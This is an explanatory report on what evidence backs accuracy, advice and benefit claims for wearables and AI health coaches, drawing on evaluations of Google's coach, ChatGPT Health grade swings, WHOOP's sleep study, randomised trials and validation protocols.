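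The marketing is much less technical. Google launched its Health Coach worldwide in May 2026 at $9.99 a month. It advertised the product as "A coach that actually knows you" and the user's "fitness coach, sleep expert and health and wellness advisor", and in India also called it "backed by science". WHOOP promises "highly personalized" answers, and Oura, Garmin and Strava have introduced AI-written insights. General chatbots compete with these products. OpenAI's ChatGPT Health accepts Apple Watch data, and Anthropic promises that Claude will help people "detect patterns across fitness and health metrics", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

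### Four properties of good advice

These promises can include four claims about an answer. The table shows how a coach could fail to meet each one when someone asks whether they sleep better after exercise.

| Property | An answer that lacks it | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct arithmetic | It gives an average of 7 hours 10 minutes when the records give 6 hours 50 | Calculate the answer independently and compare |
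| Factual accuracy | It says that evening exercise always ruins sleep | Have qualified people check the statements against research and guidelines |
| Real personalisation | It quotes the user's average, then gives the caffeine tip that everyone gets | Swap in another person's records and see whether the advice changes appropriately |
| Consistency | It says yes today and no tomorrow, from the same records | Ask repeatedly in new conversations |

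A coach can have any of these without the others. Personalisation is especially easy to fake. Google's raters judged, yes or no, whether a response was based on personal data, so a response that mentions the user's sleep last week and then gives generic advice could earn a yes.

### Google's tests of its own agent

*The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive published evaluation. The researchers, most of them at Google, built an experimental agent on Gemini 2.0 and compared its parts with the same model without the added tools and instructions.

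| Task | Model | Sample | Google's agent | Gemini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code to analyse health data | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 173 tests based on 25 questions | 75.5% passed at the first attempt | 58.4% |
| Answering exam questions on heart disease, hormones, sleep and fitness | Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2,145 questions | 83.6% correct | 81.8% |
| Answering questions that mention the user's circumstances | Gemini 2.0 Pro | 50 questions, 17 lay raters | 96.9% rated trustworthy | 38.7% |
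| Summarising wearable data and medical records | Gemini 2.0 Pro | 30 people's records, 5 doctors | 96.4% rated comprehensive | 64.2% |

The code results come closest to testing arithmetic. The agent passed only 79% of the tests after five attempts, even though experts had already turned each question into a precise specification. Real users ask vague questions, such as "Am I getting fitter?", so the agent must first plan the analysis. In a separate test of planning, it earned 75.6% of the available points. Its score for checking whether there was enough data was lower, at 66.5%, compared with 5.3% for Gemini alone. A coach that skips this check might compare only two nights after exercise with 28 others and report a pattern.

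The trust ratings are harder to interpret because the agent barely improved on Gemini's exam results, yet lay raters found it trustworthy two and a half times as often. The agent could search the web and cite sources, which probably explains much of the difference in trust. Citations are useful, but people without medical training can't easily tell whether a cited source supports the advice.

To test the whole system, the researchers took records from 50 real people and had another Gemini model play each person in conversation. Twenty lay readers and five health experts then compared the transcripts with those from two simpler systems. The lay readers ranked Google's agent first 49% of the time, and the experts did so 80% of the time. This is good evidence that the design beat two alternatives built on the same model, but the comparison included no human coach, and nobody tried following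 the advice. Heydari and colleagues state that their agent doesn't represent any product. It took an average of 205 seconds to reply, so a commercial coach that answers quickly probably works differently.

Winslow and colleagues studied an early version of the product, which about 13,300 Fitbit users tried between October 2024 and February 2025. Users liked seeing trends in their data and disliked generic or repetitive answers. Interactive training raised agreement between raters from 0.22 to 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Higher agreement makes the ratings more dependable, but it doesn't show that the coach's answers were good. The results section doesn't report how often the coach made factual errors or gave harmful advice.

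### Same records, different grades

In January 2026 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler gave ChatGPT Health a decade of Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps. He asked it to grade his cardiovascular health from A to F, and it gave him an F, according to MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026). When he repeated the question, the grades ranged from F to B. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Apple Health Integration Flaws Exposed in New Report* (2026) adds that the chatbot kept losing track of his age and gender.

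An F and a B can't both be right for the same records, so repeating the question exposed an error even though no reference method exists for such a grade. Consistency testing is therefore valuable for scores that are hardest to check in other ways.

According to Cult of Mac, OpenAI couldn't reproduce such extreme swings and said ChatGPT might weigh data sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next. One journalist's experience can't establish how common the problem is. The federal health official in MedCity News' account had a very different experience with the same product.

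Claude gave Fowler a C, but it relied on some of the same analysis that the cardiologist Eric Topol had found questionable, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Consistent grades aren't necessarily accurate, since a coach that always gave everyone a C would be consistent.

A proper test needs many repeats. Suppose a coach gives someone a C 70% of the time, a B 20% and a D 10%. The chance that two answers match is

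0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54,

so two requests would produce different grades almost half the time, even though one grade is clearly the most common. A handful of matching answers is also weak evidence of stability. If 20 repeats all give the same grade, the true rate of other grades could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Research in other fields suggests that consistency depends heavily on the task:

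- *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility* put repeated questions about bone stress injuries to five chatbots and scored their consistency from 1 to 3. ChatGPT averaged 2.56 and Copilot 1.89.
- In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, GPT-5-mini judged the quality of scientific studies five times over. All five ratings were identical in 62% of cases.
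- In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash marked 435 geometry exams four times, using 28 yes-or-no criteria. The pass or fail result was the same all four times for 94.7% of students.

The exam result isn't directly comparable, because passing or failing is a coarser outcome than a letter grade. But it suggests that a company could produce the same heart grade every time by defining the criteria in advance, having ordinary software calculate the grade, and using the language model only to explain it. The company would still need evidence that the grade meant something.

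### From good test results to "expert coaching"

Expert ratings of sample answers support a claim about those samples. In *Reproducibility and quality of hypertrophy-related training plans*, for example, experienced coaches scored muscle-building plans from GPT-4 and Google Gemini from 1 to 5 on features such as goals, health screening and monitoring. *A professional assessment of training plans for muscle hypertrophy and maximal strength* used a similar method for GPT-3.5 and Gemini. A coach reading a plan can notice that it lacks a health screening, but can't see whether the client later gets hurt or drops out.

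*Uncertainty-aware federated temporal learning with explainable LLM-based coaching* describes a 16-week case study in which GPT-4 performed about as well as human experts on personalisation and safety. The study's length makes it more like real coaching, but a case study can't show how often a coach makes rare, serious mistakes across thousands of customers.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, cover many more questions, but most don't test advice. Mirhosseini and Sefidgar (2026), in *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?*, reviewed eight benchmarks that involve people's own health data. In the six with public questions, 99.5% of the tasks asked for data analysis, such as finding an average or a trend. The remaining 0.5% covered advice, data quality and setting up tracking. An AI model did much of the sorting and was about 90% accurate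 in the researchers' checks, so the exact share is uncertain, but the imbalance is very large. Some questions made no sense, such as one asking on how many days the user had slept 519 minutes or less "today".

Scores for open-ended answers also depend on the grader. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, uses an AI grader. *MeditronFO* (2026) replaced that grader with another model, and the same AI system scored 6.9 points higher on the full test and 11.6 points higher on the hard questions. An advertiser that quotes a HealthBench score without naming the grader could therefore mislead people even if the number is correct. Running the same grader again won't solve this. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserted errors into HealthBench answers to look for blind spots in the grading, and found that a second round gave much the same results as the first.

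User satisfaction is evidence that people like the coach, which matters because they may ignore advice from one they dislike. But users can miss faults that professionals see. In Heydari and colleagues' final test, lay readers rated the two simpler systems about equally, while experts put one of them last in 67% of comparisons. In an earlier test, 31 people had their own conversations with the coaching part of Google's agent. They generally preferred it to plain Gemini but rated it lower on measuring progress, which is a large part of a coach's job.

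It is equally hard to estimate from complaints how often AI coaches give bad advice. *‘The coach suggested I ditch my dog’* (Blake, 2026) reports that users found some of the Fitbit coach's advice "unhinged", and TechRadar's *‘All of these states are made up’* covers complaints about invented information. Google had feedback from more than 500,000 users of the preview, according to Google (2026), so even if only one in 1,000 had received absurd advice, that would be more than 500 people.

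Google also says that its evaluation of the coach involved more than a million human annotations and 100,000 hours of work. Those figures measure effort and don't show how well the coach was rated. To support "sleep expert", Google would need something like a blinded comparison in which its coach and qualified sleep coaches advise the same range of customers, including some whom a good coach would send to a doctor. Google would have difficulty defending "expert" as puffery, because the same page mentions leading medical experts and "evidence-based insights".

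### When the chatbot makes the claim

Suppose a customer asks an AI coach how accurate its sleep tracking is, and it replies, "95% for every sleep stage." Nobody at the company wrote or approved that sentence. Whether it counts as the company's advertising claim is largely untested in American law.

The argument for holding the company responsible is fairly strong. Section 5 isn't limited to advertisements and doesn't require intent. The company chose the model, wrote its instructions and put it in front of customers. A statement about the product's accuracy can also affect purchases after someone has bought the device, because a subscriber decides every month whether to keep paying.

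The company could reply that a private answer to one customer isn't advertising, that it couldn't have checked the sentence beforehand, and that it warns users about mistakes. The FTC's decision to set aside its *Rytr* order helps the company only to a limited extent, because here the company's own software is misinforming its own customers.

The best-known authority is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a chatbot on the airline's website gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The decision doesn't bind American courts and didn't concern advertising law, but its reasoning would apply easily to an AI coach that misstates its own accuracy.

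In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case over a false statement by ChatGPT, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because warnings about errors made it unreasonable to take the output as fact. A company that sells its chatbot as a "sleep expert" would have more trouble using this defence, since its marketing encourages people to rely on the answers.

The content of the statement should matter too. "You will cut your injury risk by 30% if you follow my plans" promotes the product, while "go to bed at ten" is advice. Bad advice counts mainly as evidence against the company's advertised claims about the coach's reliability. Frequency also matters, because a regulator would have a much better case if the coach gave thousands of people the same inflated figure than if one user got it to make a strange remark. Answers that vary between users would also make a class action harder, as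 varied advertisements might in the case against Oura.

Companies can avoid much of this risk by having the coach answer questions about accuracy and benefits only with approved text, then testing it with hundreds of differently worded questions. The FDA's wellness policy is another reason to control the wording, because a coach that writes its own notifications could say "you may have tachycardia" instead of "talk to your doctor".

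### When an update outdates the evidence

Heydari and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0, while the geometry exam study used the newer Gemini 3.8. Results for the older model may well understate what a current coach can do, but they can't support a precise claim about its abilities. Mirhosseini and Sefidgar recommend continuous re-evaluation because language models change quickly.

An AI coach can also make new mistakes even as its average score improves. Suppose an update raises a coach's score from 900 to 920 correct answers on a 1,000-question test. The update might have corrected 60 wrong answers but introduced 40 new errors. If those errors include answers about exercising with a heart condition, the new version could be more dangerous despite its higher score. A company should run the same questions before and after each update, compare the answers one by one, and have experts review any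 that got worse. Winslow and colleagues also recommend checking for such regressions. The FTC's order against Workado, which requires timely evidence, gives companies a legal reason to do this.

A coach's advice can change with updates to its language model, instructions, tools or memory rules, or to the wearable. Li (2026), in *Google Health 5.11 rolling out with Fitbit Air Health Guardian*, reports that an October 2026 update to Google's app improved its sleep tracking. If the new software records less deep sleep than the old, a coach comparing October with November might tell someone that their sleep has deteriorated. ChatGPT seems to have made this kind of mistake with Fowler's records. According to 9to5Mac, his resting heart rate appeared to change when he got a new Apple Watch with different sensors, and the chatbot didn't seem to account for this. To avoid such errors, a coach needs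 to know which device and software version produced each reading.

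## Claims that a product improves fitness, sleep or performance

An AI coach with accurate readings and sensible advice might still not improve anyone's health. For a benefit claim to be true, users have to learn something they didn't already know, change their behaviour because of it, and keep up the change long enough to benefit. A ring could correctly report every morning that its wearer slept five hours, but this may not help someone who is being woken by a newborn baby.

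A useful measurement may not produce a measurable benefit. *Wearable devices and cardiovascular health* (Hughes, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) summarises the AMALFI study, a randomised trial of 5,040 older people in the UK that compared a 14-day electrocardiogram patch with usual care. After two and a half years, the patch group had 26% more diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, which can lead to a stroke. Stroke rates did not differ significantly between the groups, although the trial couldn't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

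### Why subscribers' data can mislead

Makers of wearables can easily compare customers' first week with their twelfth, but the numbers can improve even if the product does nothing. People who buy a fitness band have often just decided to get fit, and might have exercised more anyway. Someone who buys a sleep tracker after an unusually bad month will probably sleep better the next month regardless, because more typical months tend to follow extreme ones, an effect called regression to the mean. A Boston runner who subscribes in January will probably run more by April because the weather is warmer.

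Dropout can create a gain out of nothing. Suppose 1,000 people subscribe, of whom half sleep 440 minutes a night and half sleep 360, so the average is 400. Nobody's sleep changes. After 12 weeks, 450 of the long sleepers still wear the band, but only 150 of the short sleepers do. The average among the remaining members is

(450 × 440 + 150 × 360) ÷ 600 = 420 minutes.

The company could wrongly report that its members now sleep 20 minutes longer. It could avoid this error by comparing only people who have data from both weeks, but that would leave out everyone who quit, including people who quit because the product wasn't helping.

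Data on committed users can be misleading, as a 12-month weight-loss trial shows. *Wearable-Measured Physical Activity Goal Adherence and Body Composition Change* (Bizhanova, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who more often met their activity goals lost more body fat and more from their waists. Yet the intervention group had smaller reductions over time than the comparison group, particularly among men. A company that looked only at adherence might have concluded that its programme worked.

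### Where WHOOP's 20 minutes come from

In April 2025 WHOOP announced that people who wore its band daily got "20 extra minutes of sleep per night". It called consistent wear "a catalyst for better health" and ended the headline with "Here's the Proof". The figure comes from *Wearing WHOOP More Frequently Is Associated with Better Biometrics and Healthier Sleep* (Grosicki, Fielding and colleagues, 2025). The paper, written mostly by WHOOP staff, studied 11,914 subscribers over 12 weeks.

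The study compared members who wore the band every day with members who wore it fewer than five days a week. It had no data on non-members or on members before they got the band. Average sleep duration didn't change over the 12 weeks.

Daily wearers already slept 37 minutes longer than occasional wearers in the first week. Grosicki and colleagues adjusted for first-week sleep, which reduced the gap to 20 minutes, but regression to the mean could explain much of what remained. Suppose one week of data predicts later sleep only loosely, so people typically move halfway back to their group's average. The groups' averages are 37 minutes apart, so a daily wearer and an occasional wearer who slept equally long in the first week would typically differ by about 18 minutes later, even if the band had no effect.

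The researchers also compared different weeks for the same person. People slept about 15 minutes longer in weeks when they wore the band much more than usual than in weeks when they wore it much less. This is better evidence because it removes stable differences between people, but travel or illness could affect both sleep and wear. The researchers acknowledge this kind of problem and give the example of someone who wears the band more while training for a marathon.

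The exercise figures are also flawed because a band can't record a workout when it isn't being worn. People logged 124 more minutes of activity in high-wear weeks than in low-wear weeks, but only 4.4 more minutes per day of wear. Over seven days that comes to 31 minutes, so most of the 124 probably reflects extra days of recording. The same problem affects the 90 additional weekly minutes that WHOOP advertises for daily wearers.

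WHOOP's announcement also cites Granger causality, a test of whether past values of one thing help predict another. About 11% of the tests linked earlier wear to later resting heart rate, and 7–10% linked earlier heart rate to later wear. Chance alone would produce about 5%. These results give little reason to think that wearing the band lowered anyone's heart rate, and Grosicki and colleagues state that their study can't establish causation.

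WHOOP claims in a more recent company description that daily wearers "get over two extra hours of sleep". It probably multiplied 20 minutes by seven nights, but "per week" appears only after the exercise figure in the same sentence, so some readers will think the claim means two extra hours a night.

### What randomised trials have found

The evidence that trackers make people more active is fairly good. Ferguson, Olds and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of wearable activity trackers to increase physical activity and improve health*, reviewed 39 systematic reviews covering about 164,000 participants. They concluded that trackers add roughly 1,800 steps and 40 minutes of walking a day, and reduce weight by about 1 kg. At an ordinary pace, 1,800 steps take only about 18 minutes, but the figures for steps and walking time come from different analyses.

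A smartwatch maker shouldn't cite the 1,800 figure, because it combines pedometers with consumer trackers. The only analysis that reported a step difference for consumer trackers alone found 951 extra steps a day. The effect also seems to fade. One of the reviews found 1,127 extra steps a day after four to six months, but only 494 in follow-ups of up to four years.

Ferguson and colleagues had critically low confidence in 34 of the 39 reviews, although the three best gave similar results. After examining 51 reviews, Longhini (2024) also concluded with moderate certainty that wearables may increase activity. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. Many of the programmes included counselling or other support, which a person who buys a watch online doesn't get.

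The evidence for better health is weaker. Ferguson and colleagues found small and often non-significant effects on blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar, and little evidence of an effect on quality of life. The gains in aerobic fitness came mainly from people with lung disease or in cardiac rehabilitation. *Effectiveness of Wearable Trackers on Physical Activity in Healthy Adults* (Tang, Moore and colleagues, 2020) pooled 12 trials of healthy adults, who are closer to the typical customer, and found no significant effect on weight. A 2026 meta-analysis of older adults with health conditions, *Effectiveness of interventions using activity trackers and smartphone applications*, found increased activity but no benefit for mobility, quality of life or mental health.

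Walking more is probably good for most people, so an advertiser might argue that it will improve users' health. People with raised blood sugar who walked 2,000 more steps a day at the start of the NAVIGATOR study, which Hughes and colleagues describe, had about 10% lower cardiovascular risk. But nobody assigned them those steps, and illness can make people walk less. A few hundred extra steps a day might also have too small an effect to detect in a trial lasting a few months.

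*Exercise in Obesity* describes a Singaporean trial that assigned 800 people to a Fitbit, a Fitbit with cash rewards, a Fitbit with donations to charity, or no tracker. At six months, the cash group did best, with 29 extra minutes of moderate or vigorous exercise a week. At 12 months, activity had fallen less among people with a Fitbit alone or with donations than in the control group. Neither the trackers nor the incentives improved weight or blood pressure.

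The best-known negative result is from the IDEA trial of 471 overweight young adults. Everyone received a diet, exercise goals and group counselling. After six months, researchers gave half of them a wearable that tracked their activity, while the others recorded theirs on a website. At two years, the wearable group had lost 3.5 kg and the website group 5.9 kg, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Wearable Technology Combined With Lifestyle Intervention for Long-Term Weight Loss* (2016). About a quarter of the participants didn't complete the study.

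NHLBI's *Innovative Approaches for Diet, Exercise, and Activity (IDEA)* explains that both groups monitored themselves, so the trial compared a device with a website. It doesn't show that wearables make people gain weight, and the device dates from the early 2010s. Still, without the website group, the device's maker could have truthfully advertised that users lost 3.5 kg, and few readers would have guessed that people without the device lost more.

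### Trials of current products and of guided training

A small randomised trial tested WHOOP's effect on sleep. In *Effect of wearables on sleep in healthy individuals* (2020), 32 people wore the band and kept a sleep diary for one week, and kept only the diary for another. With the band, they reported better sleep quality and napped slightly more, but their total daily sleep didn't change.

The trial predates WHOOP's current band and its AI coach. In *Holmes Testimony*, a June 2025 statement to Congress on behalf of WHOOP, Holmes (2025) said the company would "ultimately" run randomised trials of the health impact of "WHOOP-guided behavior change". The published evaluations of Google's experimental coach mostly concern the quality of its answers, which doesn't establish that customers get fitter.

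A trial of an AI coach would need to separate the coach's effect from the wearable's. Researchers could give everyone the same watch, then randomly assign half to use the coach. If the control group had no watch, any benefit might come from the step counter rather than the coach.

Training guided by heart rate variability needs a similar comparison. In the usual design, one group of athletes trains hard only when their variability is within its normal range, while the other follows a fixed plan. If the guided group improves more, that could be because it rested more. A stricter trial would give the other athletes the same number of easy days, randomly timed, so that only the timing differed. A good result would support only the rule tested, so a company that combines variability with sleep and temperature in a secret formula would need a trial of its own score.

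WHOOP cites a 2020 study of runners who followed their Recovery scores. The study provides more direct evidence than WHOOP's subscriber data, but the runners may have had fewer injuries simply because they trained less, regardless of what the score measured.

### What happens when the feedback is false

Several experiments have tested the effects of feedback by giving people false reports. Gavriloff, Sheaves and colleagues (2018), in *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports*, gave 63 people with insomnia a watch that reported good or bad sleep at random. By evening, those who had received bad reports felt 0.79 standard deviations less alert and 0.55 standard deviations more tired. Their performance on a vigilance test did not differ significantly.

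False feedback can also affect performance. Pacific Standard's *The Placebo Effect Even Works for Sleep* describes an experiment in which students who were told they had slept badly tended to do worse on a stressful arithmetic test, however well they felt they had slept. A second experiment with 114 students got the same result on that test. This time, according to The Psychologist, the researcher who dealt with the students didn't know what feedback they had received.

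*Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets on Affect, Behavior* (Zahrt, Evans and colleagues, 2023) is a longer study of false step counts. The researchers gave 162 adults an Apple Watch for five weeks. After the first week, some of the watches showed 40% fewer steps than the wearer had taken. Compared with people who saw accurate counts, those who saw the low counts had lower self-esteem, worse mental health and a less healthy diet. Their resting heart rate rose by about four beats per minute, against less than one in the accurate group, and their blood pressure also rose.

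The physical effects only just reached statistical significance. Zahrt and colleagues measured many outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they call their results preliminary. Actual step counts didn't change in any group, including the group shown accurate counts. Showing people counts that were 40% too high had little effect, so the results don't suggest that inflated counts help people.

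A single bad sleep score may have little effect on healthy sleepers. Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022), in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, emailed people a false score of either 92 or 22 out of 100. Among the 46 people they analysed, the low score had no detectable effect on sleep over the next week or on worry at bedtime. The insomnia experiment measured how people felt during the day, so the two results don't contradict each other.

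Together, these experiments suggest that an inaccurate insight can do harm even if the user never acts on it. In the orthopaedic study, Apple Watches missed 29% of steps at slow walking speeds, not far from the 40% error that Zahrt and colleagues used. A person recovering from surgery could therefore see a discouragingly low step count every day for weeks.

The experiments also show why some trials need a placebo. If a made-up report can change how people feel, a real one may improve their reported sleep because they expect it to. Participants in the WHOOP trial knew which week they had the band, and the improvement was in their own ratings. *Validating the Efficacy of a Mobile Digital Therapeutic for Insomnia (WELT-I)* describes a sham app that looked and worked like the real one but offered only general sleep education. A wearable trial could give control participants a real band with generic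 tips, which would avoid upsetting them with false low scores.

An advertisement crediting an improvement to personalised analysis would mislead people if generic tips worked just as well, even though customers who feel better may have benefited, whatever the cause.

### Three advertising lines

"Helps you move more" is the easiest of the three to support. Randomised trials support it for trackers in general, and a placebo control matters less if researchers count steps with a separate device. The company would still need reason to think its product works like those in the trials. "People who use activity trackers typically walk somewhat more, especially in the first months" would fit the evidence better. Neither wording supports a claim about weight or blood pressure.

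WHOOP's evidence does not support the claim "Members sleep 20 minutes longer". Both groups in the study were members, so the claim presents a difference between members as a benefit of membership. Buyers will probably take it to mean that they will sleep longer, but the small randomised trial found no change in total sleep. A company could accurately report that "members who wore the band every day slept longer than those who wore it less often, and already did so in their first week".

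None of these studies provides the evidence needed to claim that a product helps users "recover faster". WHOOP's press release similarly claims that the band helps members "recover better", but the study behind it didn't measure how quickly anyone regained their strength or speed after hard training. A rising Recovery score wouldn't be enough, because the company would be using its own formula to prove its own claim. The FTC required randomised trials for the performance claims made for Ultimeyes and Lumosity, whatever courts decide about such trials in general. A suitable trial would put athletes through the same hard week of training, give half of them the product's real advice and half generic advice, and measure how long each athlete took to return to their usual performance.

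## Matching evidence to each claim

Researchers and the electronics industry have published test protocols for the most common wearable measurements, so a company advertising a wearable doesn't have to design its own tests. The protocols are voluntary, but they could still matter in a dispute because the FTC gives great weight to the accepted norms of a research field.

### Who wrote the protocols and what they require

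*Recommendations for determining the validity of consumer wearable and smartphone step count* (Johnston, Judice and colleagues, 2020) sets out a protocol for testing step counters, developed by INTERLIVE, a network of six European universities and the technology company Huawei. The protocol requires at least 45 participants: 15 children, 15 people aged 13 to 64, and 15 older adults. Two observers count the steps on video. Participants first walk, run, climb stairs and cycle in a laboratory, then do simulated chores such as vacuuming, and finally wear the device for at least 24 hours of ordinary life. Johnston and colleagues cite a wrist tracker whose average error was at most 5.2% on a treadmill but 17.5–22.8% in daily life. They suggest that errors of up to 10–15% may be acceptable for the general public, and 5% for clinical trials.

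Mühlen, Stang and colleagues (2021), in *Recommendations for determining the validity of consumer wearable heart rate devices*, did the same for heart rate, using an electrocardiogram (ECG) or a validated chest strap as the reference. They ask researchers to report skin tone and the share of missing readings. Huawei partly funded their work. The network has since covered energy expenditure and maximal oxygen uptake, according to *Using Free-Living Heart Rate Data as an Objective Method*.

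The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), an American trade association, described its first heart rate standard as voluntary (CTA, 2018). *Assessing Heart Rate Using Consumer Technology Association Standards* (2021) applied it to 23 people, who wore four devices and a chest strap during 57 minutes of sitting, chores, walking, running and cycling. The standard required at least a quarter of participants to have lighter skin and at least a quarter to have darker skin, and it set minimum shares for low and high body mass index.

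Johnston and colleagues criticised CTA's original step-count standard for testing only healthy people on treadmills, and CTA has since revised it. CTA's *Physical Activity Monitoring for Heart Rate* (2023) still covers laboratory conditions, but a companion standard from the same year covers real-world use. A device must meet all of CTA's accuracy criteria to pass.

For sleep, Dial and colleagues cite 2023 recommendations that de Zambotti, Goldstein and colleagues wrote for researchers. CTA also has performance criteria for sleep trackers. The usual reference is polysomnography recorded on the same night.

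V3 is a broader framework for any sensor-based health measure. Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues wrote it mainly for clinical trials but intended it to help anyone using such measures (*Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)*, 2020). Verification tests the sensor on a bench, for example by putting an accelerometer on a table that shakes at a known rate. Analytical validation compares the algorithm's output with a reference method in people. Clinical validation checks whether the output identifies or predicts a meaningful state in the intended users. A company could pass only verification and call its product "validated". *Modernizing and designing evaluation frameworks for connected sensor technologies in medicine* says that word means very different things to different groups.

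### One advertisement, four claims

Here is an invented wristband advertisement: "Our AI reads your heart-rate variability with 97% accuracy, scores your recovery and helps you train smarter." It contains an AI-capability claim, a measurement claim, a score claim, and a final phrase that combines advice with a claimed benefit. The table gives a test for each claim. The sample sizes and thresholds are illustrative, and a company could defend different ones if it set them before seeing any results.

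| | "Our AI reads" | "97% accuracy" | "Scores your recovery" | "Helps you train smarter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study design | Run the AI and ordinary pulse-detection software on the same recordings | Wear the band and the reference device on the same nights at home | Train for eight weeks with the scores hidden | Randomised trial lasting 12 weeks, in which both groups wear the band |
| Reference method | ECG | ECG, over the same part of the night | Power in a five-minute cycling test | Timed run, with timekeepers who don't know the groups |
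| Sample | The same 100 adults as for accuracy | 100 adults who resemble the customers, five nights each | 60 recreational athletes, tested twice a week | 250 recreational runners |
| Statistic | Difference in average percentage error | Average percentage error, with its 95% confidence interval | Difference in power between each person's high-score and low-score mornings | Difference in improvement between the groups |
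| Success threshold | The AI's error is smaller, and the confidence interval excludes zero | The whole interval is at or below 3% | At least 2%, and the interval excludes zero | The advised group improves more, and the interval excludes zero |
| Wording for weaker evidence | "Our software estimates" | "Within 7% of a chest strap on average, in 13 healthy adults asleep" | "Compares last night with your usual levels" | "Shows your overnight trends beside your training plan" |

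Taken literally, the claim "our AI reads" needs only engineering records showing that a trained model does the reading. A comparison with ordinary software matters if buyers will think the AI makes the readings better.

The 97% figure is harder to support because it could mean several things. In the study by Dial and colleagues, the Oura Gen 3 ring's heart rate variability readings had a correlation of 0.97 with the reference, but their average error was about 7%. A copywriter could call that correlation "97% accuracy", while many buyers would expect readings within 3% of the truth. The best of the five devices had an average error of 6%, so the band would need about half that error to meet this expectation. The review *Heart rate variability* reports that errors in detecting beats can inflate some variability measures by more than 30%, which is another reason not to rely on correlations.

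The sample size affects how much room the company has. If people's individual average errors have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the margin of error with 100 people is

1.96 × 2 ÷ √100 ≈ 0.4 percentage points,

so the band would need an average error of 2.6% or less to support a 3% claim. With 13 people the margin would be more than a full point.

The advertisement also doesn't say that the readings come from sleep. If the app shows daytime readings, the company needs a daytime study too. It could model that study on *Quality in Question* (Sinichi, Gevonden and Krabbendam, 2025), in which 40 people wore four devices while sitting, doing arithmetic, breathing slowly and standing up.

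Goldsack and colleagues require a composite such as the recovery score to be validated as a whole, along with each measure in it. Where no reference method exists, they put more weight on whether the measure is associated with a real outcome. In the recovery study, the athletes should also rate their own readiness before each cycling test, so that the company can check whether the score adds information beyond those ratings and the previous day's training.

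On its own, "Train smarter" might be puffery, but after a percentage and a score it probably implies that following the band's advice improves training. V3 doesn't cover that claim, and Hughes and colleagues note that validation studies don't have to prove efficacy. The company therefore needs a trial, and both groups should get the same number of easy days.

Suppose runners' improvements vary with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 1 point, which is about 30 seconds for someone who runs 10 kilometres in 50 minutes. The number needed in each group is

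2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2.5² ÷ 1² ≈ 98.

Recruiting 250 runners allows for about 50 to drop out. The trial could still miss rare dangerous advice. If none of 125 advised runners came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 2.4%, so qualified coaches should also review a large sample of recommendations.

A company that can't run these studies could instead advertise, "Our software estimates your overnight heart rate variability and compares it with your usual level." The company would still need an accuracy test, but it could drop the percentage, the performance study and the trial.

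### Minimum evidence for each kind of claim

The last column gives the US source of each minimum. "Inference" means the minimum is a judgement based on the cases and studies and is not stated in any statute or protocol.

| Kind of claim | Minimum evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Any objective claim | A reasonable basis, held before the advertisement runs | Law |
| Establishment claim, such as "clinically validated" | The kind of proof the advertisement states or implies, with results that match the claim | Law |
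| Benefit claim about health | Competent and reliable scientific evidence; FTC staff generally expect a randomised trial, though their guidance isn't binding | Law |
| Benefit claim about sports performance | A randomised trial against a group with the same device and generic advice | Inference |
| Measurement claim | Comparison with an accepted reference method, in the intended users and conditions | Scientific guidelines |
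| Score claim | Validated inputs, plus a test of the score against an outcome outside its formula | Scientific guidelines |
| Advice claim | Blinded expert review of many answers, with repeated questions and swapped user records | Inference |
| AI-capability claim: "AI-powered" | Records showing that working AI performs the advertised function | Inference |
| AI-capability claim: "more accurate thanks to AI" | The same test with and without the AI | Inference |

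### What to disclose beside an accuracy figure

If the wristband passed its accuracy test, the company could print this next to the claim: "Overnight heart rate variability: 2.6% average difference from an ECG in 100 adults aged 20–70 sleeping at home. Software 4.2. We paid for this study." Those 25 words cover the task, comparator, population, conditions, software version and funding.

Each detail prevents a particular misunderstanding. If the task isn't stated, buyers may apply the figure to every number in the app. If the comparator isn't stated, they can't tell whether the company compared its product with an ECG or with its own previous model. A 75-year-old, or someone who wants readings at the gym, can see from the population and conditions that the study may not apply to them. Reviewers can use the version to check whether the company tested the software it now sells, and readers can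 see from the funding who had a stake in the result.

The company should publish the rest in a report: the spread of errors, the results by age, sex and skin tone, and the share of missing readings. A device can seem more accurate than it is if it discards readings when heart rate is hardest to measure. Readings can also be missing from the reference device. In the 2021 test of CTA's standard, the researchers removed 10.6% of the data from the sitting period because the chest strap had recorded a heart rate of zero. But if the band works much worse for people with dark skin, the company should say so beside the claim, because many affected buyers will never open the report.

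### When to test again

Goldsack and colleagues say that a company that changes its algorithm should repeat the analytical validation. If the hardware and firmware haven't changed, it can do this with stored sensor data. A company that keeps the raw signals and ECGs from its 100 volunteers could therefore test each new version of the algorithm without recruiting anyone else.

New hardware needs new bench tests and, unless the company can show that the signal is unchanged, new tests with volunteers. A new group of customers may also require a new study, for example if a company developed its step counter on college athletes and now sells it to people with gait disorders.

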